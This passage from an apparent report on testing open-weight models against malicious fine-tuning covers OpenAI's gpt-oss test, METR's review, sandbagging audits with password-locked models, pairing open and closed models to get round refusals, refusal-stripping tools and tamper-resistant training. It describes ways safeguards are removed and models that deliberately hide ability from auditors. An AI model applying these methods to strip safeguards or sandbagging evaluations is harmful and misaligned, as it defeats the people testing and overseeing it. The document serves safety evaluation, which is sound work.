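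The user's practical skill also matters differently in hacking than in biology. A model working at a command line can carry out an attack itself, whereas a model that plans an experiment needs someone to do it. OpenAI expects most catastrophic harm from hacking to come from advanced groups that use AI to work on a larger scale, while its High level in biology is about novices. A tester who reuses the novice from a biology test in a hacking test would therefore simulate someone OpenAI worries about much less.

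### Writing the three lines

The entries below are invented, for a biology test in which a small team trains the model and a novice uses it.

| What to state | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | "Can collect relevant data" | 20,000 published papers and all public question sets; 5,000 synthetic exercises; nothing unpublished |
| Expertise to select and check it | "Technical expertise" | One person with a doctorate in microbiology, for 200 hours |
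| Practical skill of the user | Not mentioned | No laboratory experience; an equipped laboratory for eight weeks; no outside help |

The testers should also list anything they used that falls outside these lines, such as a company's internal datasets. The 200 hours matter as much as the doctorate, because a specialist who skims a dataset for an afternoon will miss errors they would find in a month.

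Assumptions about what data the attacker has should be dated, because data can become public later. Once someone publishes a dataset that one group spent $200,000 on, later attackers can use it for free, and it can't be recalled any more than the weights can. A developer whose safety claim depends on the attacker lacking certain data should check regularly whether that data has become public.

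## Checking whether the test team matches a skilled machine-learning attacker

Two teams with the same chips, data and deadline can get very different scores from the same model. If the attacker is defined as skilled in machine learning, the test is informative only if the testers are at least as skilled. In OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, the company's own engineers acted as the attacker.

### How well a developer's engineers stand in for an outsider

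A developer's engineers know which methods and settings produced the model, and they may have unpublished techniques. Wallace and colleagues used what they describe as OpenAI's most effective internal techniques for reinforcement learning. OpenAI says they also checked their training settings with other researchers at the company. With only mild adjustment of those settings, they brought the refusal rate close to zero without lowering scores on general science questions.

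A mistake as simple as using the wrong reasoning setting can make a tester greatly underestimate a model. According to OpenAI, the released gpt-oss-120b solves 50.4% of the problems in a 2025 mathematics competition at its lowest reasoning setting and 92.5% at its highest. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scores 67.1% and 80.1%. OpenAI's testers used the highest setting, and most attackers would find it too. A good learning rate or reward function is much harder to find, so engineers who have trained similar models have an advantage.

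The test team's main disadvantage is that it is one team working to a deadline. Wallace and colleagues say there were many possible approaches, but they put most of their effort into continued reinforcement learning. They tried supervised fine-tuning and extra scaffolding only briefly, and only for hacking. Choosing a method in advance makes sense when time is short, but outsiders will try many methods over several years.

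A large number of attempts can make up for a lack of skill. Suppose that outside teams' scores on a 100-problem test follow a bell curve, with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 5. The developer's team scores 50, which is better than about 97.7% of outside teams would do. The chance that at least one of *n* independent outside teams beats it is

1 − 0.977^*n*

This comes to about 50% for 30 teams and 90% for 100. The calculation overstates the danger if outsiders copy one another, because a thousand people following the same published recipe may amount to only a few independent attempts. But one successful team may be enough, since it can publish the weights.

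The engineers also work for a company that wants to release the model, which can affect the result even if everyone is honest. In ordinary product work, engineers look for a bug when a score is disappointing. In a worst-case test, a low score supports release, so the team has less reason to spend another week checking whether a faulty reward function caused it. Nothing published suggests that OpenAI's testers held back, and they listed several ways they might have underestimated the model, but readers still have to trust that they were persistent.

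### What METR's review of the OpenAI test covered

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, all outside the company, to comment on its method. They received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini, on which OpenAI had already tried the method. They then had a one-hour question session with the testers.

METR describes the scope as intentionally narrow. Recommendations had to concern better elicitation or additional tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. These conditions exclude much of what a patient attacker might do, such as spending six months building a dataset with specialists.

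METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Its own summary of what OpenAI did with them adds up as follows:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented | Urgent | Urgent and implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

METR writes that, according to the model card, OpenAI incorporated nine of METR's 17 recommendations. The card gives no separate count for METR, only that the three reviewers together made 22 recommendations and that OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked urgent.

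These numbers are hard to reconcile. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other two reviewers made only five in total, but subtracting METR's six urgent recommendations leaves six urgent ones for them. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations. The difference between eight and nine could come from METR's request for clear criteria for the High level, which OpenAI lists as implemented and METR counts as only partially addressed.

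METR urged OpenAI to train on biology data closer to ProtocolQA, the test on published laboratory procedures, so OpenAI added the synthetic exercises in which o3 had inserted errors. METR also asked for further checks on ProtocolQA. An earlier version had overstated performance, and OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. After the reviews, OpenAI also added TroubleshootingBench, tried stronger scaffolding for hacking, and stated its assumptions about low-resource attackers. Reviewers who mostly read documents found gaps in both the training data and the tests, which suggests that even a very capable team benefits from outside criticism.

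OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations from the reviewers. One was to give the model several attempts at every test and keep the best one. OpenAI replied that it had already done some experiments of this kind and expected little additional gain from repeating every test this way. The reviewers could not check this prediction about how much ability remained to be found.

OpenAI says it set its undisclosed biology thresholds for High in advance, but it did not explain to METR its reasoning or how it had registered them. At OpenAI's request, METR cut a passage about these thresholds from its review. The passage compared the published paper with an earlier draft. METR says the approval process under its non-disclosure agreement did not change its conclusions.

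METR's review is evidence that OpenAI's method was reasonable and improved after criticism. But METR did not retrain gpt-oss itself, so its review cannot rule out that another team would have scored higher. SecureBio ran its own tests, but on a version of the model that OpenAI had retrained.

### How much ability testers miss

To measure how much of a model's ability a test team misses, researchers need a model whose full ability they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made such models by training each one to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In the coding experiments, a model with 7 billion weights imitated one with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden skill through fine-tuning, without the password.

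Let *L* be the locked model's score, *P* its score with the password, and *S* its score after the testers have done their work. The share of hidden ability they recovered is

(*S* − *L*) / (*P* − *L*)

If the model scores 20 when locked, 60 with the password and 52 after fine-tuning, the testers have recovered 80%.

On tasks with long written answers, such as coding and mathematics, Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of the hidden performance with a single good example. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. When the examples were often wrong, the model stayed below its full ability no matter how many they used. Reinforcement learning also recovered most of the skill in many cases, but it needed reasonable answers to start from. A team's success therefore depended heavily on its ability to supply good answers, which is easier to do in coding than in virology.

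*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder version that AISI and two partners later ran as a contest. Sandbagging means performing below one's ability during a test. One team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The other three did not, but two of them had distracting habits such as switching languages while reasoning. A second team of similar size had to identify the models that sandbagged.

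In the first phase, this second team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It classified only one of the five correctly. It was confident that a model called Cedar was the only one fit to deploy, but Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers and hid its ability on many tasks. In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models on up to 16 correct answers. It then classified two of the five correctly, including Cedar.

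Training on just one correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. But a worst-case tester doesn't need to know why a score rose, because any rise an attacker could produce counts.

In the contest, training a model to stop refusing did not restore the hidden ability, and neither did training it on a different test from the one where it underperformed. A team that only removes refusals could therefore miss ability that a model withholds in some other way. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model could end up withholding ability by accident, for instance when its developer uses a shallow unlearning method that hides dangerous knowledge instead of deleting it.

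The team was also short of time and never trained any model on the hacking tasks, the only ones where the second sandbagger, Oak, underperformed. Later analysis suggests that such training would probably have exposed Oak. One team and ten models, including those from a practice round, are too few to estimate how often testers in general miss hidden ability. Models locked with a password may also be easier to restore than models that underperform for other reasons.

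Both studies concern ability that a model already has. The gain from better domain training is harder to estimate because nobody knows the maximum. OpenAI's alternative methods for hacking added at most four points, but this was one team's experience with one model. Some evidence suggests that experts leave room for improvement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several experiments in which AI agents outperformed human experts at improving model training. In one, the company Prime Intellect ran a large automated search over ways to train a small language model and reported beating the human baseline. The models were small and the goal was easy to measure, so the result may not carry over to dangerous biology.

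### Whether AI agents supply the missing skill

If an AI agent can do the engineering, an attacker who lacks machine-learning skill may not need to recruit someone who has it. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on a harder job than following a recipe. They took the main research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers and asked an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to produce a publishable paper on each. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional GPU credit, and internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

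The agents did all the engineering. They repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nearly all the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

However, the research was poor. The authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents started with sensible ideas but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When reviews by other AI systems pointed out serious flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the experiment. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. A further run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed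 in much the same way.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the work with newer models, including Opus 5, so these results may already understate what agents can do.

Malicious fine-tuning is often easier than writing a good research paper, because the attacker can copy a known method and has a score to improve. This applies especially to hacking, where a program can check each answer. Agents already do well on such tasks. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. In biology, someone has to decide which data are worth training on and notice when a rising score doesn't reflect useful skill, and the agents were weakest at this sort of judgement.

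The engineering was also cheap. Each agent used roughly $1,000 to $1,250 of its $3,000 budget for model use, and GPU time was extra. A tester writing a definition in late 2026 should probably assume that an attacker with a few thousand dollars can get competent engineering help for small training runs. That assumption would be premature for reinforcement learning on a model with a trillion weights, because the agents' experiments were far smaller. It is still reasonable to treat the ability to design a good training programme as scarce.

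A developer could also give 50 testing agents the same weights and budget, each with a different starting idea, and keep the best result. They would not amount to 50 independent teams, because the agents in the study repeated one another's mistakes even when their underlying models came from different companies.

### Checks on the team's strength

A developer can first test its team on a model with a known hidden ability. An outside group locks a model of similar size with a password and gives it to the team. The team has the same hours and methods as in the real test, and the developer publishes the share of the hidden ability that the team recovered. Taylor and colleagues have released their models, so a team can practise on those. One good example is often enough to unlock a model, so a team that recovers only half of the hidden ability has a serious problem. Full recovery shows basic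 competence but is weak evidence of skill in domain training.

A developer could run a similar check for domain training using a pair of models, like the filtered and unfiltered protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained. The developer could train a pair of small language models in the same way and see how close its team can bring the filtered model to the unfiltered one.

Learning curves show whether the team stopped too early. Testers should plot the score against the amount of training, the amount of data and the number of attempts per question, and continue until increasing any of them no longer helps. On an ordinary scale, a curve can look almost flat while there are still large gains to be made. Suppose that every doubling of training adds 5 points. Going from 900 to 1,000 steps then adds less than 1 point, but an attacker who trains for 10,000 steps would gain about another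 17. On a scale where each doubling takes up the same width, the curve would be a straight line and the continued improvement would be easy to see. Wallace and colleagues plotted their biology training on an ordinary scale. Even a curve that has levelled off shows only that one method has stopped improving, and a different method might do better.

Testers should also keep a record of the methods that failed. OpenAI's paper reports several disappointing attempts to improve hacking performance. In one, the testers had gpt-oss reword another model's successful solutions before training on them, in case the unfamiliar style was holding it back, but this didn't help. The record would be more useful if it gave the hours spent and the number of settings tried for each method, because otherwise an outsider cannot tell whether a method failed or the team gave up on it quickly. Kirgis and colleagues'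 agents, for example, kept research logs and rejected promising ideas after experiments too small to settle the question.

The most direct check is to have a second team work separately with the same weights, budget and deadline, without knowing what the developer's team tried. The second team should have no stake in the release, and its right to publish should be settled before it starts. If this is impossible, a developer can look at what outsiders have built from earlier open models. Wallace and colleagues did this on a small scale by testing Perplexity's Deep Research, which the company had apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate how much web browsing could add to an open model.

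With two teams, it is worth comparing which problems they solved as well as how many. Suppose that one solves 40 out of 100 problems, the other solves 42, and *m* of these are the same. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches, and the same formula gives a rough figure for how many problems teams of this quality could solve between them:

(40 × 42) / *m*

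If 36 problems overlap, the estimate is about 47, only slightly above what each team managed alone. If only 24 overlap, it rises to 70, and the two teams have already solved 58 different problems between them. The formula assumes that one team's success on a problem is independent of the other's. In practice both teams will tend to solve the easy problems, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If the developer's limit is 50 and the overlap is 24, neither team's score is safe to rely on until someone combines their methods and reruns the test.

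## Deciding which other models and tools the attacker may use

A strong test team can still underestimate an attacker if it tests the released model on its own. Someone planning an attack can give the model a search engine, connect it to specialist software, or get help from a stronger model that a company hosts. The system boundary is the line between what the testers count as part of the attacker's system and what they leave out. They can draw it in three main places:

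- Around the weights alone, so that the model answers only from what it learned in training.
- Around the weights, a search tool and a scaffold.
- Around the weights and other models, including closed models that are stronger but refuse harmful requests.

Results for the weights alone are the easiest to repeat and compare, but few real attackers would work that way, because search and basic scaffolds cost almost nothing. Letting the attacker also use closed models is more realistic, but the result goes out of date whenever a company launches a better closed model, and it is hard to tell how much of the danger comes from the open release.

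Attacker definitions tend to leave out which other models and tools the attacker may use. None of the five clauses in OpenAI's definition covers them. Zhang doesn't include an attribute for them either, and counts the ability to connect a model to outside tools and services as technical sophistication. Two attackers could therefore be coded identically on Zhang's attributes even if only one of them can use a leading closed model.

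### Search and scaffolds

Search matters most when the developer has filtered dangerous material out of the training data, because search can supply the kind of text that O'Brien and colleagues had to put in their filtered models' prompts.

It is unclear how much protection the filter still gives when the model can search the web. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts find answers in their field online better than non-experts do, so a model that knows the field may also search better than one that doesn't. They knew of no direct test of this in large models. A developer that relies on filtering should therefore test the filtered model with search on, and ideally compare it with an unfiltered model of similar general ability. Suppose that without search the filtered model scores 20 and the unfiltered one 50, and that with search they score 44 and 52. Search has then cut the filter's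 protection from 30 points to 8.

Testers also have to stop the model from looking up the answers. For ProtocolQA, OpenAI blocked certain sources, including a large website of laboratory procedures. A real attacker could read that website, so the block may also have removed some help that the test should have allowed. Questions based on unpublished work, like those in TroubleshootingBench, mostly avoid this problem.

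It is hard to separate a scaffold's contribution from the model's. For this reason, *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) recommends that people who publish AI hacking tools test them with at least two models. The same check helps when judging a model release. Suppose a scaffold raises a new model's score from 20 to 45 and an existing open model's from 18 to 42. Most of the new model's score then comes from a scaffold that attackers could already use, and the release adds only 3 points. If the existing model reaches only 25 with the same scaffold, the release adds 20 points, although testing the weights alone would have shown a difference of 2.

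### OpenAI's stand-ins for other systems

OpenAI gave its simulated attacker the model's weights, web browsing and, for hacking, a command line with security tools, but left out combinations with other models. It used stand-ins to estimate what attackers could do with other systems.

Wallace and colleagues used Perplexity Deep Research to represent an open model with search. They relied on a news article and social media posts as evidence that it used DeepSeek R1, and did not know whether Perplexity had fine-tuned the model for browsing or only added a scaffold. The product's score therefore gives a rough idea of how well R1 performed in a commercial research tool. An attacker who trained a rival model to search for biological information, as OpenAI trained gpt-oss, might have achieved a considerably higher score.

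Wallace and colleagues also compared the released gpt-oss, without browsing, to the other open models. This comparison is more even, but it doesn't show which of the models would become most dangerous with search and retraining.

OpenAI tested a "helpful-only" version of o3, which does not refuse requests. It took this version's score as an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve with a closed model by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking ones. In the hacking tests, OpenAI used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

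This is a reasonable bound for an attacker who uses o3 alone, since refusals can only hinder the attacker, but it doesn't limit what o3 and gpt-oss could achieve together, because the two models make different mistakes. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on the tacit-knowledge test, so it probably answered some questions that o3 got wrong.

A more capable closed model than o3 was also available. In July 2025, a few weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent and treated it as High in biology. An attacker could have used gpt-oss alongside ChatGPT Agent with its safeguards still on, but OpenAI's test did not cover that combination.

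### What open and closed models can do together

An unrestricted open model and a stronger restricted one can achieve more together than either can alone. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) defines the attacker by the set of models they can use. The attacker can use any model in the set at each turn, sees all earlier answers, and succeeds if any output meets the harmful goal within a fixed number of turns. If the set contains only one model, this becomes an ordinary misuse test.

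Combining an open model with a more capable closed model works because the attacker can use the open one for requests that the closed one refuses. Much of the difficult work in a harmful project can be harmless in itself, so the closed model may help with it without any of its safeguards failing.

In one experiment, the goal was to produce working programs that contained a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, succeeded on none of the 300 tasks when used alone. The open models' success rates were as follows:

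| Open model | Best result alone | Together with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

An open model's score when tested alone was a poor predictor of how useful it would be in a pair. Mixtral ranked first alone but third when combined with Claude, and Llama 2 70B looked almost harmless until it was combined with a stronger model. The exact figures call for some caution because GPT-4, rather than security experts, judged the programs, and Claude 3 Opus had helped write the tasks. All these models are also long out of date.

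Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with newer models in biology in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of their questions correctly when asked directly, mostly because it refused. It reached 50.6% when combined with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that did little better than guessing on its own. The best jailbreak they tried on GPT-5 reached 18.7%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, which refused less often, some jailbreaks did better than the combination.

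Brown and colleagues chose questions that would show this effect clearly. From 4,800 candidates, they kept 50 biology questions that safety-trained models refused, that weak models usually got wrong, and that several strong models agreed on the answer to. A real attacker would probably gain less on average, because the open model could do many of the attacker's tasks without help. The answers could also be wrong, since they come from agreement between AI models.

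### Training an open model on a closed model's answers

An attacker may not need the closed model during the attack itself. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained open models on safeguarded frontier models' answers to harmless requests, then tested the open models on hazardous chemistry. The training closed about 40% of the gap between the original open model and an unrestricted frontier model. For example, if the original open model scored 20 and the unrestricted model 70, the retrained model would score about 40.

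OpenAI gained little from training gpt-oss on hacking solutions from an early version of o3, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. Gpt-oss was already close to o3 in hacking ability, so imitating o3 could add little.

Kaunismaa and colleagues found that their method worked better with a more capable frontier model and with more training data. A released model's worst case can therefore get worse even if nobody publishes a better open model, because attackers can train it on answers from better closed models. A tester who rules out closed models as tools should also state whether the attacker's training data may include those models' answers.

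### How much to count against the open release

If the closed model supplies most of the ability, it is difficult to decide how much of a pair's score to count against the open model. In this invented example, testers give five different attackers the same 100 tasks:

| What the attacker uses | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Closed model with its safeguards | 12 |
| Older open model | 20 |
| New open model | 30 |
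| Older open model and closed model | 48 |
| New open model and closed model | 55 |

The new pair solves 43 more tasks than the closed model alone. Attackers could already gain 36 of those by using the older open model, so the new release adds only 7. The new pair also solves 25 more tasks than the new open model alone. Brown and colleagues call this kind of difference "misuse uplift". It measures what the closed model contributes, so it is most useful to the closed model's developer.

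To find out what the new release adds, compare the two pairs. Let *A* be the set of models and tools that attackers already have, *n* the new model, and *S* the best score an attacker can get with any combination from a given set. The release adds

*S*(*A* and *n*) − *S*(*A*)

In the example, the difference is 55 − 48 = 7 tasks. It is a version of the marginal risk that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, with a baseline that includes combinations of existing models as well as each model alone.

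The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, can divide the 55 tasks between the two developers. It averages what each model contributes on its own and what it adds to the other. The new open model solves 30 tasks alone and adds 43 to the closed one, so it gets (30 + 43)/2 = 36.5. The closed model solves 12 alone and adds 25 to the open one, so it gets (12 + 25)/2 = 18.5. Simply using the added tasks as shares would give 43 and 25, which sum to 68 instead of 55. The Shapley division could help in an argument about responsibility, but 36.5 is a poor guide to the release decision, since withholding the new model would prevent only 7 successes.

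Testing each open model alone can overstate or understate how much a new release helps an attacker, as the figures from Jones and colleagues show. Suppose Llama 2 70B is already available and Mistral 7B is the new release. Mistral's best result is 21 points higher than Llama's when each is tested alone, but only 7 points higher when each is paired with Claude, a difference that could be due to chance with 300 tasks. If Llama 2 13B is the existing model and Llama 2 70B the new one, the gain is 3.3 points alone but 38.7 with Claude.

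This is a problem for Tse and colleagues' proposal that open models well below the closed frontier need only lighter checks. The rule makes sense if attackers use one model at a time. But a model like Llama 2 70B could get a light check even though it is much more dangerous in combination with other models than its own score suggests.

A small gain over the existing pair doesn't show that a release is safe either. If the developer's limit were 50 tasks, the new release would push attackers over it. Five releases that each added 7 tasks would add 35 in total, even though each developer could truthfully report a small increase. Testers should therefore publish the pair's full score, its gain over what is available now, and its gain over a baseline that stays fixed for several years.

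### When a company can withdraw access

An attacker who uses a closed model depends on a company that can shut down the account. In Zhang's terms, a hosted model is infrastructure that belongs to someone else, unlike downloaded weights, which the attacker controls.

The company still has to notice the misuse. Brown and colleagues argue that it would need to examine a user's requests over time, because each one can look harmless on its own. They found such monitoring promising, though an attacker might try to avoid it by switching accounts.

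If the company bans the attacker in the example, the score for any new work falls from 55 to 30, but the attacker keeps the answers already collected and any weights trained on them. A definition should therefore state which closed models the attacker can use, with what safeguards, and for how long. Price will rarely be a reason to leave closed models out, since Zhang lists two consumer subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month in April 2026.

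The list of closed models also needs a date. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing combinations throughout a model's life, because any new release could create a new risk. If an open-weight developer discovers a dangerous combination after release, it cannot recall its model. The developer of the closed model can still change its safeguards or delay a launch, so it should test each new model together with the strongest unrestricted open model available at the time.

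### Modified weights that other people publish

Attackers can also use models that other people have already modified. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported on free software that strips the refusals from open models (republished by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*). The Financial Times used one such tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The tool's maker said people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times.

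The toolmaker compiled these figures itself. They work out to about 3,700 downloads per model, though a few popular models probably account for most of them. One person may download several models or the same one repeatedly, and many users will have harmless reasons. But even if only a small fraction of the downloads came from separate people, far more people would have unrestricted models than have the skill to make them.

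The toolmaker also said that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. A tester should therefore assume that even an attacker with no machine-learning skill can download a version without refusals almost as soon as a model is released, and can spend the whole budget on other work. A test that requires hobbyists to remove the refusals themselves would underestimate what they can do.

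The assumption is weaker for very large models and for domain training, because fewer people can manage them. Even so, Casper and colleagues cite research that found open-weight models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. They also say that model merging, which combines the weights of several models, can weaken safeguards, and that researchers have not yet tested it properly against tamper-resistant models. An attacker might use merging to combine changes that different people have published.

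Google told the Financial Times that its open models undergo "rigorous internal safety evaluations" before launch, which leaves open whether those evaluations include modified versions. With little effort, a developer can partly check whether its test attacker was strong enough by downloading the most popular altered versions of its previous model and running them through the same dangerous-capability tests, with the same search tools and partner models. If any of them scores higher than the developer's own team did before that release, the team's attacker was too weak, and the next test needs a stronger one.

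## Stating the attacker as a resource bound, as in cryptography

Listing what an attacker has doesn't settle what a model must withstand before a developer can call it safe against that attacker. Cryptographers had the same problem with codes, because someone with unlimited time could break almost any practical code by trying every key. They solved it by describing security as a game against an attacker with limited resources and stating how often that attacker could win.

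Researchers who build tamper-resistant safeguards have borrowed parts of this approach, which makes their claims precise enough to test. Many of those claims have turned out to be wrong when tested.

### A game for encryption

In a standard game for encryption, the defender picks a secret key at random and the attacker chooses two messages of equal length. The defender flips a coin to choose one, encrypts it and gives the attacker the result. The attacker wins by guessing which message was encrypted.

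Random guessing wins half the time, so cryptographers measure the attacker's advantage, the amount by which the chance of winning exceeds one half. An attacker who guesses correctly 50.1% of the time has an advantage of 0.001.

The attacker can be any program that stays within a limit on computation, including programs that nobody has thought of yet. Cryptographers call such an attacker a bounded adversary. In concrete security, they state the limit as a number of steps, and call a scheme (*t*, *ε*)-secure if no attacker using at most *t* steps has an advantage above *ε*.

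For example, a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values. An attacker who tries 2⁸⁰ of them finds the right one with probability 2⁸⁰/2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁴⁸, or about 1 in 280 trillion. The designer can widen this margin by lengthening the key, since each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys and adds very little work for honest users. Key length is a security parameter, a setting that increases the attacker's work much faster than the defender's as it is raised.

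The claim has to cover every possible attack, not just guessing keys. For many schemes, cryptographers have proved by reduction that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts have failed to solve efficiently for decades, such as one related to factoring very large numbers. Some widely used ciphers have no such proof, and people trust them because years of public attempts have failed to break them.

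### The same game for published weights

A matching game for open-weight models has these parts:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *θ* | The weights the defender publishes |
| *B* | The attacker's budget: computation, training data and number of attempts |
| *θ*′ | The modified weights the attacker produces |
| *h*(*θ*′) | The modified model's score on a harmful task |
| *τ* | The harmful-task score at which the attacker succeeds |
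| *g*(*θ*′) | The modified model's score on general ability |
| *γ* | The lowest general ability that still leaves the model useful |

The defender publishes *θ*. The attacker spends up to *B* and returns *θ*′, and wins if

*h*(*θ*′) ≥ *τ* and *g*(*θ*′) ≥ *γ*

The safeguard is (*B*, *ε*)-resistant if no attacker within *B* wins with a probability above *ε*.

The condition on general ability is needed because careless fine-tuning can damage a model so badly that it is of little use, even if it picks the right answers on a multiple-choice test. But *γ* should cover only the abilities the attacker needs. Someone who wants help with virology may not mind if the model gets worse at French. If testers set *γ* too high, they will dismiss attacks that would satisfy a real attacker.

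The defender also has to keep the model useful. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a developer could get strong tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, but the model would then be useless.

The game can also have a version of advantage. In encryption, cryptographers subtract the one-half chance of winning by guessing from the attacker's chance of winning. For weights, the equivalent is to subtract the chance that the same attacker would reach *τ* without *θ*, using whatever other models are available. The difference is the release's marginal risk, expressed as a probability.

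#### A worked case

Suppose a model scores 22 on a harmful task and 70 on general ability. The attacker needs at least *τ* = 50 on the harmful task and *γ* = 65 on general ability. The budget *B* is 200 H100-hours, 20,000 public papers and ten attempts of 20 hours each. The developer wants *ε* to be 5%.

A known fine-tuning recipe wins 20% of the time, depending on the random order in which the model sees the training examples. A tester who runs it once will probably see it fail. An attacker who runs it ten times and keeps the best result wins with probability

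1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 89%

This attacker's overall chance of success stays below 5% only if each run succeeds no more than about 0.5% of the time. To show that with 95% confidence by testing alone, testers would need about 585 runs with no successes. Those runs would take 11,700 H100-hours, almost 60 times the simulated attacker's budget, and would rule out only this one recipe.

### What the comparison with cryptography leaves out

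Nobody knows of a setting that makes a model's safeguards exponentially harder to remove, as a longer key does for breaking encryption, while leaving the model as useful as before. No one has shown that removing a typical safeguard would require solving a problem that experts believe to be hard.

Without such a proof, the claim about "every attacker within *B*" in practice covers only the attacks the testers tried. Ciphers without a proof have a similar limitation, but many specialists spend years trying to break them before anyone relies on them. Testers have usually tried only a few dozen attacks on a new safeguard, and the people who built it chose most of them.

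Released weights also have a ceiling on their security that encryption doesn't have. Someone who wants to read a particular message can't use a stranger's message instead, but an attacker who wants help with a weapon can often use a different model. Let *F* be the cost of undoing the safeguard, *R* the cost of training a comparable model from scratch, and *O* the cost of bringing another open model up to *τ*. The safeguard protects against budgets no larger than

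min(*F*, *R*, *O*)

If *F* is $2 million, *R* is $4 million and *O* is $500, the attacker has to spend $500, and doubling the strength of the safeguard would not change that amount.

Tamirisa and colleagues recognise the limit set by *R*. They assume that the attacker won't spend a significant fraction of the computation used in the original training, because with that much they could train a model with no safeguards. Tse and colleagues similarly describe the aim of tamper-resistant training as making the removal of safeguards more comparable in effort to full retraining. Even if such training fully succeeded, *R* would still be the limit. The true limit may be lower, because an attacker needs only the harmful ability and might get it from a smaller model trained on less material.

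For many releases, *O* is probably the lowest of the three, and it can drop suddenly. If another developer publishes an equally capable model with weak safeguards, the first developer's safeguard no longer matters for this attacker, however well it works. A claim of resistance should therefore state the best alternative model available and the date of the comparison.

### The conditions for immunisation

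In 2024, researchers began to write down what a safeguard against malicious fine-tuning would have to achieve. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, described a model as immunised if it meets the following conditions:

- Resistance: training on harmful data doesn't push the model's harmfulness above a limit set by the defender. Strong resistance holds however long the attacker trains. Weak resistance holds for a certain number of training steps, ideally more than the attacker can afford.
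- Stability: the immunised model does about as well as the original on harmless tasks.
- Generalisation: the safeguard works against harmful data that the defender didn't use to build it.
- Trainability: users can still teach the model harmless tasks in roughly the usual number of steps.

In the game's notation, weak resistance means that *h* stays below *τ* for every attacker with a budget of at most *T* training steps. The attacker in this framework has full access to the weights and enough harmful data, but does not have the budget to train a model from scratch. The framework covers supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning or direct editing of the weights, so it would exclude OpenAI's attacker, who relied mainly on reinforcement learning.

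Trainability is optional, since a model that nobody could fine-tune would still resist attack. But Rosati and Wehner's group expected that people with harmless purposes would then work to break the safeguard. The problem is so hard partly because of this condition. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning use the same algorithm on the same weights, and the defender has to block only the harmful kind.

### A safeguard trained against simulated attacks

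Later in 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues presented TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which they built to resist a "compute-bounded adversary". Their example of a reasonable limit is 500 steps of fine-tuning. The attacker can change the weights freely within that limit, but the tests cover only supervised fine-tuning.

TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as one that scrambles how the model processes hazardous text. The developer then simulates a fine-tuning attack of 64 steps, measures how far it succeeds, and adjusts the original weights so the same attack would achieve less. For the version meant to remove knowledge of weapons, Tamirisa and colleagues repeated this 750 times, with a second objective that preserved general ability.

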